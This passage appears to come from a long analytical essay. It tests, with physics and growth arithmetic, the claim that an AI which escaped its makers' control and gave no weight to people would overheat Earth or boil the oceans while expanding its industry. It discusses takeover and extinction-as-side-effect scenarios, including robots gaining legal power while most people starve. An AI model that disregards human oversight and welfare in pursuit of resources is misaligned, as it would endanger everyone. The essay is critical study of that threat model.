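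The argument so far supports an AI wanting some resources, but the scenario requires one that wants about a thousand times more than present civilisation uses, and an AI might be content with much less. *Can the AI be satisfied*, on the same website, describes a hypothetical AI that could mostly meet its goals with the output of a single nuclear power plant. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI with many complicated preferences will want ever more resources if even one of those preferences can never be fully satisfied. A person, for example, wants a limited amount of oxygen but can go on wanting to improve the world, so their wants as a whole have no limit. An AI might also never be certain that it had succeeded, and use more resources to raise its confidence. Or it might want to defend something forever, against aliens if necessary. Even an AI whose only aim was to paint a particular car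 red could put extra energy into checking the paint and guarding the car.

This reply is persuasive that an AI would still have a use for more power, but much less persuasive about how badly the AI would want it. The millionth power station guarding the red car adds almost nothing to the car's safety, so almost any reason against building it would outweigh that gain. The reply therefore depends on premise 6. If the AI gives no weight to people, there may be no reason against building the station, and a tiny gain is enough.

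Wanting unlimited resources also doesn't imply haste. An AI that planned to gather resources for billions of years would lose very little by spending a few extra decades on the start. One participant in the LessWrong exchange thought that the time gained by boiling the oceans would matter only to an AI that was in a conflict or was both very ambitious and impatient. Conflict is the more convincing motive. An AI that feared a rival superintelligence, or another government's, could not risk falling behind, and if several AIs were expanding, the fastest would soon own most of the industry, whatever the others preferred. Impatience could come from training, though this is a guess, since nobody has built such an AI. Developers reward systems for finishing tasks promptly, and a habit of discounting the future might survive in a system that had escaped its makers' control.

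Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, offer a more sweeping reason to expect growth. They hold that open systems naturally evolve to use and dissipate more energy, and that trying to halt the growth of intelligence is therefore contrary to the nature of life. This is at most a loose generalisation, not a law that would apply to every AI regardless of its aims, because plenty of organisms and human societies have stayed the same size for a very long time. Their more useful argument is about efficiency. AI might at first cut energy use, for example by planning better routes for the more than 40,000 large cargo ships at sea. But people tend to do more of something when it gets cheaper (the Jevons paradox), and an AI-run economy no longer held back by slow human decisions could outgrow the savings.

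Thermodynamics raises a different doubt. Past some point, an AI would have no use for the power from another reactor, which would only warm the surroundings. A patient AI might do better to save its fuel. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, known as Landauer's limit, is proportional to temperature, so a joule can do more computing in a cold place than on a hot planet. On this view, the AI should leave the deuterium in the sea because it is already stored well there.

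Whether an AI would save its deuterium depends on what it wants the fuel for. In about twelve hours, the Sun gives off as much energy as all of Earth's deuterium holds. An AI planning to capture a large part of that output would have reason to burn the deuterium early if doing so brought the larger supply forward by even a day. So the saving argument holds for an AI that means to live off Earth's own resources for a very long time. It fails for one with ambitions beyond Earth, though that AI also has the most reason to build elsewhere.

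Premise 2 is plausible in its weak form, that an AI would keep finding uses for more energy. The strong form is that the AI would want that energy within years and would accept a ruined planet to get it. That claim depends on the AI having rivals or being impatient, and proponents have argued for it much less carefully than for the weak form.

### Premise 3: the AI can build that much industry on Earth

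The shortest argument for this premise is a calculation that someone posted in the LessWrong exchange. Nanotechnology, meaning machines built atom by atom with moving parts a few nanometres across, could handle about 10 kilowatts per kilogram. Sixteen kilograms of it for each of ten billion people would therefore give off enough waste heat to melt the polar ice caps, and boiling the oceans would take "a couple more orders of magnitude".

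The first multiplication is correct. Sixteen kilograms per person times ten billion people times 10 kW/kg is 1.6×10¹⁵ W, or about 3 W for each square metre of the Earth's surface. Balbi and Lingam quote a slightly lower figure, 2.7 W/m², for added greenhouse gases, so the machines would roughly double the heating that humanity now causes.

| Nanomachinery per person | Waste heat | Per square metre | Warming without feedbacks |
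|---|---|---|---|
| 16 kg | 1.6×10¹⁵ W | 3 W | 1 K |
| 160 kg | 1.6×10¹⁶ W | 31 W | 9 K |
| 1,600 kg | 1.6×10¹⁷ W | 310 W | 68 K |

Feedbacks from water vapour and melting ice would raise the 1 K to perhaps 2.5 K in the long run. That much warming, added to what has already happened, might well commit the ice sheets to melting, but slowly. They contain about 2.7×10¹⁹ kg of ice, which takes some 9×10²⁴ J to melt, so even if all the machines' heat went into the ice, melting it would take 180 years. Most of the heat would go into the sea and out to space instead, so the melting would take thousands of years. At sixteen kilograms per person, the machines would cause a serious climate problem but come nowhere near killing people quickly.

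A hundred times as much heat would bring the surface to about 83 °C before feedbacks, which is above the threshold for a moist greenhouse. If the heat mixed evenly through the top hundred metres of the ocean, that layer would warm by 12 K in about four months. Bringing the surface to the boiling point would take about 140 times the original amount, so "a couple more orders of magnitude" is roughly right if it refers to surface temperature. The phrase is wrong if taken literally, because vaporising the oceans at 1.6×10¹⁷ W would take more than seven hundred years, even if no heat escaped.

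The figures come from Freitas's work on how much nanomachinery a careful civilisation could allow itself, which did not forecast what an AI would build. The post links to Freitas's July 2024 report, *How Much Nanomachinery Can We Have on Earth?*, and an older version of the reasoning appears in a textbook on medical nanorobots, *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999). In the textbook, Freitas assumed 10⁷ W per cubic metre of active machinery, which is 10 kW/kg at the density of water. Freitas took 10¹⁵ W as a fairly generous limit on the waste heat Earth could bear, and so arrived at a ration of 10 kg per person. The textbook also reports climatologists' speculation that twice that heat might melt the ice caps.

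The calculation also leaves out how the machines would get the 10 kW/kg they can use. Sunlight could supply 1.6×10¹⁷ W only if near-perfect panels covered the whole globe, and most of that would not be new heat, because the Earth already absorbs most of the sunlight that reaches it. Older stories about runaway nanorobots had them feed on living matter. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, estimated that burning the whole biosphere would release about 10²³ J, which would last about a week at 1.6×10¹⁷ W. The machines would need fusion or breeder plants. Submarines have run on compact fission reactors since the 1950s, but nobody has built a reactor on the scale of a nanomachine.

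#### The dispute over nanotechnology

People dispute whether such machines could be built. The engineer Eric Drexler worked out the theory in *Nanosystems* (1992), which includes an electric motor with a power density above 10¹⁵ W per cubic metre. A passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *More energy* includes his caveat that a cubic metre of these motors presumably couldn't be cooled well enough to run steadily. The 10 kW/kg in the LessWrong calculation is a hundred million times lower, but still about ten times the upper end of the range that Freitas gives for living tissue.

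Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, was the most prominent critic. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), a survey by Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, records his verdict that self-replicating mechanical nanobots are impossible. Smalley argued that the fingers of an atom-placing machine, being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to work in so small a space and too sticky to let go of what they held. In a passage the survey also quotes, Drexler complained that critics were rejecting the idea by reflex because its consequences seemed too large. He compared them to someone in 1940 refusing to believe measurements on uranium because an explosive a million times stronger was unthinkable. That is a fair point about some critics, but it does not answer Smalley's objection, which was about chemistry.

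Other people accept the chemistry but doubt that the machines could copy themselves quickly. Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, described a factory the size of ordinary equipment, made of many tiny fabricators, and argued that it could duplicate itself. The blogger selenite0 thought the basic design could be made to work, but that it would need a great deal of supporting infrastructure and could not copy itself nearly as fast as Phoenix described. Of the criticisms, this one matters most to the thermal scenario, which relies on machines multiplying quickly. More than twenty years later, nobody has built such a factory to settle the question. The development programme in Freitas and Merkle's *Nanofactory Roadmap* is still a research proposal in its latest version, dated 2025.

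Living cells show that some nanoscale machines can copy themselves, but cells do it in water, out of soft materials, and at the speed of bacteria at best. They don't prove that diamond machinery can copy itself while handling 10 kW/kg. A superintelligence might quickly work out how to build such machinery, or might find that it is impossible, as Smalley argued. The calculation therefore assumes, without proof, that the machinery can be built.

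#### Doing it with ordinary machines

The premise can hold without nanotechnology, but the machinery would be much heavier. A rack of Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips draws about 120 kW and weighs about 1.4 tonnes, so it draws a little under 0.1 kW/kg. If every watt at the lethal level ran through such racks, they would weigh more than 200 billion tonnes. An existing nuclear plant takes about 500 tonnes of concrete and steel per megawatt of electricity. At that ratio, the plants needed to power the racks would weigh about four trillion tonnes, more than three times the mass of everything people have built and not yet torn down.

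Forethought calculates that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth would support a hundred trillion humanoid robots if each ran on 100 watts, as a human body does. People have so far made fewer than 100,000. Reaching a hundred trillion would take a billionfold increase, or thirty doublings.

No law of physics forbids any of this, and an industry that builds more of itself can grow a thousandfold in ten doublings. But the weights matter for Kaveh's complaint about hauling material around the globe. With present designs, an AI would have to build the equivalent of human civilisation several times over in concrete to cause lethal warming. Better designs would need less material, perhaps far less, but the less they need, the more they resemble the disputed machines. Premise 3 is likely to be true given enough time. Whether it holds within a few months or years depends on engineering that nobody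 can yet assess.

### Premise 4: heat is the limit, and machines tolerate it better

Two recent papers assert that heat will stop AI from growing. *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) lists energy and heat among the barriers to AI-driven research and predicts that heat will become a barrier first, because greenhouse warming is already visible. Zhu and Zhu think thermodynamics will be AI's main bottleneck in the coming decades, ahead of data and capital.

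Neither gives a good reason. Greenhouse warming comes from gases that a carbon-free industry would not emit, and waste heat would have to grow about seventyfold to match greenhouse warming. A warmer Earth radiates more heat, so there is no maximum to how much it can shed, contrary to Zhu and Zhu's claim that the planet's outlet for heat is already near its maximum capacity.

Nachtrieb and Smith have a firmer argument that heat would become a limit before fuel did. Under steady exponential growth, the time to reach any limit is k/r, where r is the growth rate and k depends on how far away the limit is. They get a k of about 10 for a surface at 100 °C. Putting their figure for deuterium into their formula, with energy use growing at 15 per cent a year, gives a k of about 22 for running out of fuel. An economy powered by fusion would therefore heat the surface to 100 °C in less than half the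 time it took to exhaust the sea's deuterium. But their model leaves out materials other than fuel, so it cannot show whether heat would become a limit before a shortage of one of those did.

Some materials do look scarce. *Re-examining the Role of Nuclear Fusion* estimates that enough demonstration-type fusion reactors to meet 30 per cent of world energy demand would hold about 2 per cent of the world's helium. At that rate, reactors supplying about 15 times present energy use would hold all of it, while the extra warming would be well under half a degree. The paper also raises concerns about the supply of beryllium, which several designs use to multiply neutrons. Sulphur could be a similar problem for a builder of nanorobots. Freitas found that its scarcity might slow replication as much as 41-fold in the designs of the time.

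These shortages depend on the reactor's design. The beryllium multiplies neutrons to help make tritium, so a reactor that burned only deuterium would not need it, and engineers can choose coolants other than helium. Forethought argues more generally that scarce resources have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes or mined better, and that the human body shows how much can be made from carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. It expects energy to be the final limit, with room for a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold increase. The historical argument deserves some caution, because past economies grew by a few per cent a year and had decades to find each substitute. An industry that doubled every year would have to find them far faster, and Forethought allows that resources could be a bottleneck along the way.

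Local cooling limits how tightly an AI can pack its machines, but it has little effect on how many the AI can run until the Earth's whole surface is warm. A reader's comment under Rosenthal's post *The Kelvin Limit* cites a 2003 paper by Victor Zhirnov and colleagues on the densest possible array of electronic switches. Even if each switch used the theoretical minimum of energy, the array would give off 5 to 10 megawatts per square centimetre, about a thousand times the heat flow at the surface of the Sun. Engineers avoid this by spreading the switches out. The lethal level of waste heat, spread over all of Earth's land, is about 140 W per square metre, comparable to the centre of a big city.

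The other half of the premise is that machines can stand heat that people cannot. This is close to certain for lethal warming. Data centres already operate in deserts, and an average temperature of 27 °C would only raise their cooling bills. It is much less obvious at the surface boiling point. Silicon chips now run at 60 to 90 °C and need surroundings cooler than themselves. Machines of diamond or sapphire might survive far hotter conditions, since Freitas puts the softening point of sapphire at about 2,070 K, but they would become less reliable. In one example, a nanoscale force sensor gives a false reading 0.2 per cent of the time at 300 K, 3 per cent at 500 K and 16 per cent at 1,000 K. An AI would therefore have selfish reasons to stop well before the sea boiled, but not to stop at 12 K of warming.

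The AI could also try to increase the amount of waste heat its industry can release without warming Earth. Shading the planet is the simplest way, because each watt of sunlight kept out allows one more watt of waste heat at the same temperature. With all sunlight blocked, industry could release 1.2×10¹⁷ W and leave Earth no warmer than today. Freitas considered giant sunshades but rejected them because they would devastate photosynthesis. He also calculated that industry on an Earth with no atmosphere could release about 2×10¹⁶ W at the planet's present temperature. An AI indifferent to people could use either method, and people would then starve in the dark or suffocate rather than die from heat.

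Construction speed could also limit the industry's growth. If building is slow, the heat arrives later, leaving more time for something else to happen first. If building is fast, the industry may pass the lethal level of heat output before the climate has fully warmed in response. The upper ocean takes two or three years to warm, and an industry that doubled every year would grow four to eight times larger in that time. The builder, and anyone else watching the planet's temperature, would therefore learn late how far the industry had grown.

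This suggests that premise 4, that heat is the limit that finally stops the machines, is stronger than the argument needs. It is enough that nothing else stops them below about a thousand times present energy use, since an AI that gives no weight to people would not treat the lethal level as a limit. That weaker premise is fairly likely if substitutes for scarce materials are found in time. Ocean loss does require the stronger premise, and the machines' own need for cooling counts against it.

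These premises are in tension with premise 5. Better technology would make it easier for an AI to build a lethal amount of industry on Earth. But light machines that copy themselves quickly would also be easier to launch into space, so an AI that had them would have less need to expand on Earth.

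## When it would happen: growth rates and dates

Figures for the boiling of the oceans range from a few days to four centuries, partly because they measure different things: the date when heat on Earth becomes lethal, the heating window (how long industry heats the planet before growth continues elsewhere), and the delay an AI would accept by keeping Earth livable. The three can differ enormously. For example, an AI might not overheat Earth until 2150, and might gain only a week by doing so. The date depends on when rapid growth begins on Earth and how fast it is, while the window and the delay depend on how quickly industry could expand into space.

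### The growth formula

Energy use that grows at a steady rate r is e^(rt) times its present level after t years. To find when it reaches k times today's level, set e^(rt) equal to k and take natural logarithms:

t = ln(k)/r

Energy use a thousand times today's would be just below the lethal level, and 11,000 times today's would keep the surface at 100 °C.

| Growth in energy use | r per year | Doubling time | Time to 1,000 times | Time to 11,000 times |
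|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical, about 2.3 per cent a year | 0.023 | 30 years | 300 years | 404 years |
| 15 per cent a year | 0.15 | 4.6 years | 46 years | 62 years |
| Doubling every year | 0.69 | 1 year | 10 years | 13 years |
| Doubling every month | 8.3 | 1 month | 10 months | 13 months |

Nearly all the disagreement about dates is about the growth rate, r. Using the surface boiling point as the threshold instead of lethal warming multiplies k by eleven but adds only about a third to the time. Replacing historical growth with monthly doubling divides the time by 360. Disagreement about when the growth starts is also about r, since the start is the year in which someone expects r to jump.

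The formula gives the date when industry's heat output reaches the lethal level, but the ocean would take time to warm after that. If industry doubled every year, the top hundred metres of the ocean would be 12 K warmer about a year and a half later. If it doubled every month, the lag would be four or five months, and industry would grow more than twentyfold in that time. Land warms faster than water, so people far inland would have less time.

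Because of this lag, warming the ocean "within a few months," as MIRI puts it, would require faster growth than it might seem. An industry that started with all of today's energy use would have to double about every eleven days to warm the upper ocean by 12 K in six months.

### Projections that need no takeover

The 400-year figure that Hossenfelder popularised goes back at least to Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego. In Do the Math's *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), Murphy noted that American energy use had grown by about 2.9 per cent a year since 1650, lowered the rate to 2.3 per cent for convenience, and asked how long the world could sustain that growth. A UC San Diego article describes a version of the calculation in which energy use starts at 18 terawatts and Earth's surface reaches the boiling point in just over 400 years. The heat balance gives 409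 years from the same starting point, so the arithmetic is sound.

Murphy meant his calculation as an argument that growth will not stay steady, rather than as a forecast, because steady growth would lead to an absurd result within a few centuries. He called his own assumptions "deeply flawed" and wrote that this was the whole point. The growth rate he used is realistic enough. Nachtrieb and Smith put the growth of world energy use between 1964 and 2024 at 2.14 per cent a year, which, if it continued, would bring the Earth's surface to 100 °C in 435 years.

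#### The Kelvin Limit

Nachtrieb and Smith's projection is far shorter. They start from the 633 exajoules that the world now uses each year, let it grow at 15 per cent a year, and reach their Kelvin Limit in 67 years. Correcting their starting temperature shortens this to 62 years. In his post *The Kelvin Limit*, Rosenthal calls the 67 years an upper bound, since lethal warming would come sooner. At 15 per cent growth, energy use would pass the lethal level after 47 years. But 67 years is an upper bound only if the assumed growth rate is right.

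The 15 per cent growth rate comes from data centres, whose power demand grew by 12.7 per cent a year from 2015 and by 15 per cent a year over the last five years. Nachtrieb and Smith describe this as AI's electricity use, although the figures cover data centres in general. In 2024 data centres used 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, or about 1.5 exajoules, which is roughly 1/400 of all energy use. The 67-year projection therefore applies the growth rate of a very small sector to all the energy the world uses.

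Data centres growing at 15 per cent a year need about 7 gigawatts of extra supply in a year, but for the whole world to grow that fast, it would have to add some 3,000 gigawatts in the first year. If data centres kept growing at 15 per cent indefinitely and all other energy use stayed where it is, they would take 40 years to match today's total energy use, and the Kelvin Limit would be 107 years away instead of 67.

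Later in the paper, Nachtrieb and Smith run a computer simulation that separates AI's energy demand, which grows at 15 per cent a year, from all other demand, which grows at 2 per cent. Solar panels cover Earth's land by about 2100, and the deuterium in the sea runs out in 2200, some 30 years later than their simple formula implies. The simulation leaves out any effect of heat on growth. By the time the deuterium ran out, industry would be using nearly four billion times as much energy as today, and the heat balance would put Earth's surface at about 8,000 K, hotter than the surface of the Sun.

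The paper also lists reasons why AI's growth might slow long before that. Electricity could become too expensive, and chips could become more efficient. Companies could shift from training models to running them, which takes less power per task, and developers could run out of human-written text to train on, perhaps by 2032. None of these is certain to slow growth. An AI that designs its own hardware and generates its own training data would avoid some of them, and the Jevons paradox could cancel the savings from better chips. But a projection of 15 per cent growth across the whole economy for a lifetime holds only if none of them slows growth.

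The past growth of data centres does not limit r either. People order, finance and build today's data centres. If AIs ran the mines and factories as well, growth could be much faster than 15 per cent, and the recent record would be a poor guide to it.

#### The 6.5-year countdown

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives the shortest projection, 6.5 years until global warming reaches 1.5 °C, beyond which Zhu and Zhu expect an irreversible ecological collapse. Part I sketched four possible paths for the heat of civilisation but put no dates on them. Earth currently absorbs 1.36 watts per square metre more than it radiates, and so gains about 2.19×10²² J a year. Zhu and Zhu take the climate to be 0.3 °C short of 1.5 °C and calculate that warming it by that much requires 1.42×10²³ J, which would take 6.5 years to accumulate at the present rate.

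Hardly any of that surplus comes from computers. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that carbon emissions are the main cause and that AI's waste heat is currently minor. All human energy use amounts to about 3 per cent of the surplus, and data centres' use to less than a hundredth of 1 per cent. The countdown is a projection of greenhouse warming and would be the same without AI.

Zhu and Zhu add a scenario in which uncontrolled computing shortens the countdown to four or five years. By their figures, the additional heat would have to average ten to twenty times humanity's total energy use over that period. Data centres would have to start doubling their power immediately, and keep doubling it every three or four months. Even then, the temperature would rise by 0.3 °C, compared with the lethal rise of 12 °C.

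#### Extinction as a side effect that people accept

Zhu and Zhu, like Nachtrieb and Smith, assume that nobody stops the growth, but do not explain why people would let it kill them. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, offers an explanation. It classifies ways in which AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all people. Critch and Tsimerman wrote their scenarios for readers who ask how this could happen, and they stress that none of them is inevitable.

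In one scenario, most people die even though nobody sets out to kill humanity. Language models handle most business correspondence by 2026, and humanoid robots become common from 2027. By 2028 or 2029 people are arguing over whether robots deserve moral rights, and some places eventually grant them. In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons, and they soon become the main producers and consumers. Most people are now too poor to matter as customers, and humans are too few to have much influence as voters. In more and more regions, covering farmland with solar panels pays better than growing food. Machines kill the people who rebel, and most of the rest starve within a few years after farming ends. Many people in the scenario accept all this as an unavoidable side effect of industrial progress.

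This scenario resembles the thermal claim because people die as a side effect of industrial growth. But here robots gain power mostly by legal means, and people run short of land. By the growth formula, land would run short first. Panels on all the world's cropland would supply roughly 30 times present energy use, which takes about five doublings, while a thousandfold increase takes ten. Critch and Tsimerman's years don't come from a growth model, though, and can't be used to work out how fast the panels would spread. The scenario helps explain why nobody might intervene, but it is much less useful for estimating dates.

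### How fast an AI-run industry could double

The growth in the lower rows of the table requires an industry that builds more of itself with little human labour. Forethought has made the most detailed public estimate of how fast such an industry could grow. It used two methods, both of which assume today's machinery and an unlimited supply of skilled AIs to direct it.

The first method is to estimate how long factories take to produce their own value in new equipment. In 2022 the value American manufacturers produced was a little under half the value of their physical capital, so a factory that made only factory equipment could double itself in about two years. Better management by AIs might make this two to four times faster. The second method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would have to work to pay for its own construction. A simple calculation gives five months. Forethought raises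 this to between one and two years to allow for complications, then lowers it to about a year or less because AIs would also do the design and management that people are now paid for.

Both methods therefore give an estimate of about a year for the first doubling. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double. Elsewhere in the same article, however, Forethought puts the initial doubling time at "a few years". Ten doublings would take 10 years if each took one year, but 30 years if each took three.

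Growth could then accelerate, and the formula would give too late a date. Forethought looked at how costs have fallen in other industries as output rose, and expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. A thousandfold increase would then take 5.4 years instead of ten, and an 11,000-fold increase would take four months more.

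Taken literally, this rule would produce an infinite number of robots after six years, so something has to stop the acceleration. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines the same mathematics for AI's own abilities. Growth towards infinity appears very difficult to achieve once feedback is modelled in separate steps, and a maximum percentage growth rate would turn accelerating growth back into an ordinary exponential. Forethought takes its maximum from biology, where fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. In the example above, energy use would already be near a thousand times today's level when the doubling time fell to six weeks, so a maximum based on rats would hardly change the date of lethal warming.

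A more serious problem is that the formula starts from all the energy humanity uses, while robots begin with almost none of it. At 100 watts each, the humanoid robots made so far would use less than 10 megawatts in total. Their number would have to double about 21 times to match humanity's present energy use, and another ten times to exceed it a thousandfold. If it doubled every year, this would take about 31 years instead of ten.

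AIs might skip much of this early stretch by taking over machinery that already exists. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of *AI 2027*, expects superintelligent AIs to create a robot economy within months. Luisa Rodriguez, summarising his interview with 80,000 Hours in October 2025, says they could do this by converting car factories to make robots, much as governments converted civilian factories in wartime. Forethought also expects a one-off gain of about tenfold in physical output from AIs directing human workers. If energy use rose by the same factor, that would be the first of the three tenfold increases needed for a thousandfold increase.

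Converting existing factories would speed up growth only at first, however. Once AIs had converted them all, they would have roughly as much industry as the world has today, and every later doubling would require new mines, factories and power stations. So even if AIs built a robot economy within months, warming might not become lethal that quickly.

Growth this fast could reach even distant physical limits soon. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments about whether AI could speed up the economy enormously, considers physical limits very unlikely to prevent such growth this century because the economy is so far from them. That is a reasonable claim about whether explosive growth could begin, but the review's examples of limits, which include the speed of light and the minimum energy of computation, leave out waste heat. If energy use doubled every two years, it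 would rise about a thousandfold in twenty. The 80,000 Hours summary of Shulman's interview also predicts that very fast growth would soon reach the waste-heat limit.

### When rapid growth would start

People who expect fast growth can still disagree by decades about when it will begin. In the 2025 podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded a company that aims to automate all work, gave timelines of 2045 or later. They doubted that AI would improve itself explosively but were convinced that the economy would eventually double every year or two. If energy use doubled that fast from 2045, it would reach a thousand times today's level between 2055 and 2065. Economic output could grow faster than energy use, which would make the date later.

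The start also depends on when AIs can manage without people, because an industry that needs human workers can grow only as fast as they can do their share of the work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AIs could keep increasing their own numbers even if every human died. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it may never happen.

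#### Kokotajlo's thousandfold increase

The best-known early date comes from Kokotajlo, who thought energy use was likely to rise a thousandfold sometime in the 2030s, according to a contributor to the LessWrong exchange about boiling the oceans. The original source is *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from November 2023. In it, Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues said when they expected AI to be able to do 99 per cent of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely, and when they expected "the energy consumption of humanity or its descendants" to be a thousand times greater.

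For the automation of remote jobs, Kokotajlo's median estimate was 4 years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. They drew their answers to the energy question as probability curves, and Kokotajlo does not state a year for it in the dialogue's text. In the comments under *AI Timelines*, a reader asked why Kokotajlo seemed to expect the energy increase as long as four years after the automation of remote work. Kokotajlo replied "Good catch" and tried to reconstruct his reasoning: AIs would probably be able to do nearly all work within about a year of being able to do remote work, but automating the economy would take longer.

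Kokotajlo thus accepted the reader's interpretation, and adding four years to his median of 2027 gives about 2031. The report of a thousandfold increase in the 2030s is a fair, if slightly vague, account of his view at the time. Because 2027 was his median, he thought later dates were about as likely as earlier ones.

The participants did not defend these dates in detail. Erdil said he was sceptical of arguments with such wild conclusions, and that someone could tell an equally compelling story against a thousandfold increase within 10 or 20 years. Kokotajlo answered that wildness was a poor guide to truth compared with models and debate. They then agreed to discuss remote jobs instead, which take up most of the dialogue.

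One reader put the chance of a thousandfold increase in world energy use within 10 to 20 years at less than 0.1 per cent. Energy use had grown only about tenfold in the past century, and the fastest doubling in the reader's figures, from 1960 to 1978, took 18 years. Power stations take 5 to 10 years to build, and the reader doubted that an AI could build any one of them much faster, though it could build more at once. Another participant replied that the worry was that a million superintelligences commanding an obedient nation might design an economy that grew this fast, and that nobody expected such growth from anything resembling human industry.

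The historical record is strong evidence about economies that people run, so anyone who predicts a break with it bears the burden of proof. But the record can't rule out a break, because no past economy had workers that factories could produce. Still, the date of 2031 has become harder to defend. Energy use has barely grown since 2023, so to grow a thousandfold by the end of 2031 it would have to start doubling every six months now, about twice as fast as Forethought's initial estimate.

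Even if Kokotajlo's date for an industry large enough to overheat Earth proved right, Earth would not necessarily overheat, because AIs might build that industry elsewhere. The question covered all the energy used by humanity or its descendants, wherever they used it. A Dyson swarm, a great number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, would count in full even if none of its energy reached Earth. One reader thought that large-scale fusion or structures of this kind could plausibly appear within five years of AIs matching people.

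## Objection: industry would move into space before Earth overheated

The Sun emits about 3.8×10²⁶ W, roughly 18 billion times the lethal level of waste heat on Earth, 2.1×10¹⁶ W. An AI that wanted as much energy as it could get would therefore find nearly all of it away from Earth. In 2023, according to the *Transcript* of the session, a host of the podcast Bankless asked Yudkowsky why an AI couldn't "just blast off of the Earth" and leave people alone.

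Waste heat strengthens the objection, because everything that runs on Earth has to lose its heat through the same 5.1×10¹⁴ m² of surface, whereas in space each new machine can add its own radiator. A sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance has about 80 million times Earth's surface area. Even if an AI were willing to run its machines on a planet at 100 °C, they would use less than a billionth of the Sun's output. An AI that planned ahead might see little point in filling Earth with reactors it would soon outgrow.

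The objection is right that most of the growth would happen in space, but the growth would start on Earth. Energy use would have to double about 44 times to go from today's level to the Sun's whole output, and waste heat on Earth becomes lethal after ten doublings. The objection works only if the AI moves its growth off the planet within those ten doublings, which it would have to do with mines, factories and launchers on Earth.

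### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known plan for the move comes from a paper about aliens. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, wanted to show how easily a civilisation could send probes to other galaxies, which would make it more puzzling that nobody has visited ours. The probes need a star's worth of power, so the two Oxford researchers worked out how to turn the planet Mercury into a Dyson swarm. The plan goes as follows:

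1. Machines build one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Sunlight there is about 9,000 W/m², and Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of it becomes usable power, which makes 3 gigawatts.
2. A tenth of the power drives electromagnetic launchers that throw material off the planet, at a cost of about nine megajoules per kilogram. The rest goes into refining and losses.
3. Within five years, factories turn half of that material into solar collectors and place them in orbit around the Sun.
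4. The new collectors beam their power back to Mercury, and the launchers throw off more material.

On these figures, the original panels launch about 33 kg of material a second. By the tenth year, the original square kilometre of panels has grown to about 670 square kilometres. Although each cycle takes five years, the cycles begin to overlap, and growth settles at one doubling roughly every eight months. Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days. At that growth rate the swarm expands about sixtyfold in four years, so most of Mercury's mass leaves in the last four.

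The middle of the timetable matters more for Earth than the end. The collectors would overtake humanity's present energy use in about the eleventh year, and would supply as much power as the lethal level in about the eighteenth. An industry on Earth that started with all of today's energy use and doubled every year would reach the lethal level after ten years, well before the collectors supplied that much power. If the AIs had to start with the few robots that exist now, growth on Earth would take about 31 years, and after an early landing on Mercury the collectors would reach that level well before industry on Earth did.

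#### How far to trust the timetable

Other estimates are much longer. An appendix to *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008), which reports a search for such structures around other stars, puts the construction time at probably much more than a thousand years. It compares the work with building cathedrals and the Great Wall of China, and cites an energy requirement equal to 800 years of the Sun's output, roughly enough to pull Jupiter apart. Overcoming Mercury's gravity takes only 1.8×10³⁰ J, which the Sun emits in about 80 minutes. The thousand-year figure is therefore little guide to how long self-replicating machines would take if they used a small planet.

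*Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) considers a more modest project based on Mars. Setting up the equipment would take about four years, and the swarm would produce enough power for Earth about fifty years after the first spacecraft left. The schedule was based on a large spacecraft landing on Mars in 2024, which did not happen.

The fast plans differ from the slow ones in assuming automation. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) has astronauts closely supervising the factories, and suggests that only a civilisation that already had a Dyson sphere might manage to build a fully robotic factory. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs full automation before it can start, though they allow humanity "the next few millennia" to develop it. Anyone who accepts the takeover scenario has already accepted most of the automation assumption,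 since the AIs in that scenario run an industry without people.

A more serious problem with the plan is waste heat, which is also what drives industry off Earth. If only a tenth of the energy spent goes into overcoming gravity, and most of the rest turns into heat on Mercury within four years, the planet would boil, because its surface would have to radiate at about 13,000 K, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. Armstrong and Sandberg mention cooling the planet's core as a worry, but they don't work out the heat from the mining.

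A lighter swarm would avoid this. Armstrong and Sandberg's budget allows for collectors half a millimetre thick, but they note that a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts, would probably work, and it would need only one five-hundredth as much metal. If Mercury's surface stayed below 1,000 K, launching that much would take between 20 and 200 years, depending on how much of the refining the AI did in orbit. Even with the heavier collectors, heat wouldn't delay the early part of the timetable, because the power used on Mercury in the eighteenth year would add only about 280 W per square metre to a surface that already gets far more from the Sun.

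### What the first step asks of Earth

Mining Mercury starts with a shipment from Earth. A square kilometre of collectors weighs 3,900 tonnes at Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of 3.9 kg per square metre. The mines, launchers and factories would add a large but unknown amount. Armstrong and Sandberg's preferred estimate for the mass of a self-copying machine is 30 grams, based on an acorn, and their upper bound is 500 tonnes. That bound comes from a probe Freitas designed in 1980, which would have taken 500 years to copy itself.

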